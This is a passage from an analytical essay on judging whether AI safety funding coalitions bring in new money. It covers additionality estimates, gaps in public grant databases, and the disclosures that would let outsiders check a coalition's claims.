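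GiveWell acknowledges that these adjustments involve more guesswork than most of its analysis and can give a false impression of certainty. It needs a single best guess to decide on a grant, but it also publishes the 25th and 75th percentiles of its estimates. Even if those percentiles are well judged, the true value would fall outside the range between them about half the time.

The method also covers only the short term. GiveWell doesn't model the chance that a government will later take over a new programme that a charity has shown to work, but considers it separately. An estimate for an AI safety fund could similarly miss money that a new organisation attracts several years after its first grant.

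GiveWell has sometimes checked its guesses by finding out what happened to programmes it decided not to fund. A coalition could do the same with its narrowly rejected applicants. The Alignment Project, for example, turned down 41 shortlisted applications. If 10 of them later found equivalent funding elsewhere, this would suggest about a quarter of the funded projects might have done so too. The true share is probably higher, because other funders would presumably also prefer the stronger projects.

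### Gaps in the grant data

These methods all require a record of past grants, and the records for AI safety are incomplete. Coefficient states that it committed $351M to three areas of AI safety work in 2025. According to Manifund, Coefficient's public database lists only $324.3M for its entire AI fund that year, about $27M less. Some of the difference may be in a second Coefficient fund, which covers catastrophic risks more broadly and lists $85M for 2025. But an analyst who used the AI fund's $324.3M as the baseline could credit a coalition with $27M that Coefficient was already giving.

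The gap for 2026 is larger. By 1 November, the database listed $240.6M for the AI fund but omitted the $160M grant to Resolution, which would raise the total by two thirds. Omitting a grant from the baseline year makes a coalition look more additional, while omitting one from a year when the fund is running makes it look less additional.

Smaller funders' records have similar problems:

- The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lacks about 123 grants worth $4.9M, or 14% of everything the fund gave. The 2025 figures are complete, so the gap affects a trend more than a comparison with last year.
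- The same database showed $0.3M for the fund's 2026 grants until EA Funds added seven back-dated ones. Within two weeks the figure was $0.69M.
- BlueDot Impact reports $3.5M in rapid grants, but the list that visitors can browse contains only $2.09M.
- Schmidt Sciences has named 21 projects in a second group of AI safety grants without publishing an award date or a total.

An analyst should save a dated copy of the data and use the same source for the years before and after a fund's launch. If a funder changes how it records grants in between, the change can look like new money.

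### What a coalition would have to publish

Outsiders could check most of a coalition's claim if it published five facts:

- how much each member contributes in each year, with cash, in-kind support and conditional pledges listed separately
- how much each member gave to the field in each of the previous three years, and how much it gives in each year of the fund, both inside and outside it
- what each member had budgeted for the field before it agreed to join, and when it approved that budget
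- which contributions came from another member or will go to another grantmaker
- how much the coalition has paid out so far

In the $60M example, the estimate ran from $4M to $37M. If these facts settled the first three steps, only displacement and crowding in would remain uncertain, and the width of the range would shrink from $33M to $10M. In practice, the range would be somewhat wider than $10M because members don't always follow their budgets.

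AI safety funders who won't publish their budgets could promise to raise their combined giving to the field from, say, $40M to $70M a year, instead of announcing a $30M fund. Relabelling existing grants wouldn't help them keep that promise. Mitchell and Wickstead similarly suggest a single target for climate and development finance together, so that governments gain nothing by moving aid from one to the other. The funders would still have to explain how much they expected to give without the coalition, because in a field that grows by 75% in a year, $40M would become $70M anyway.
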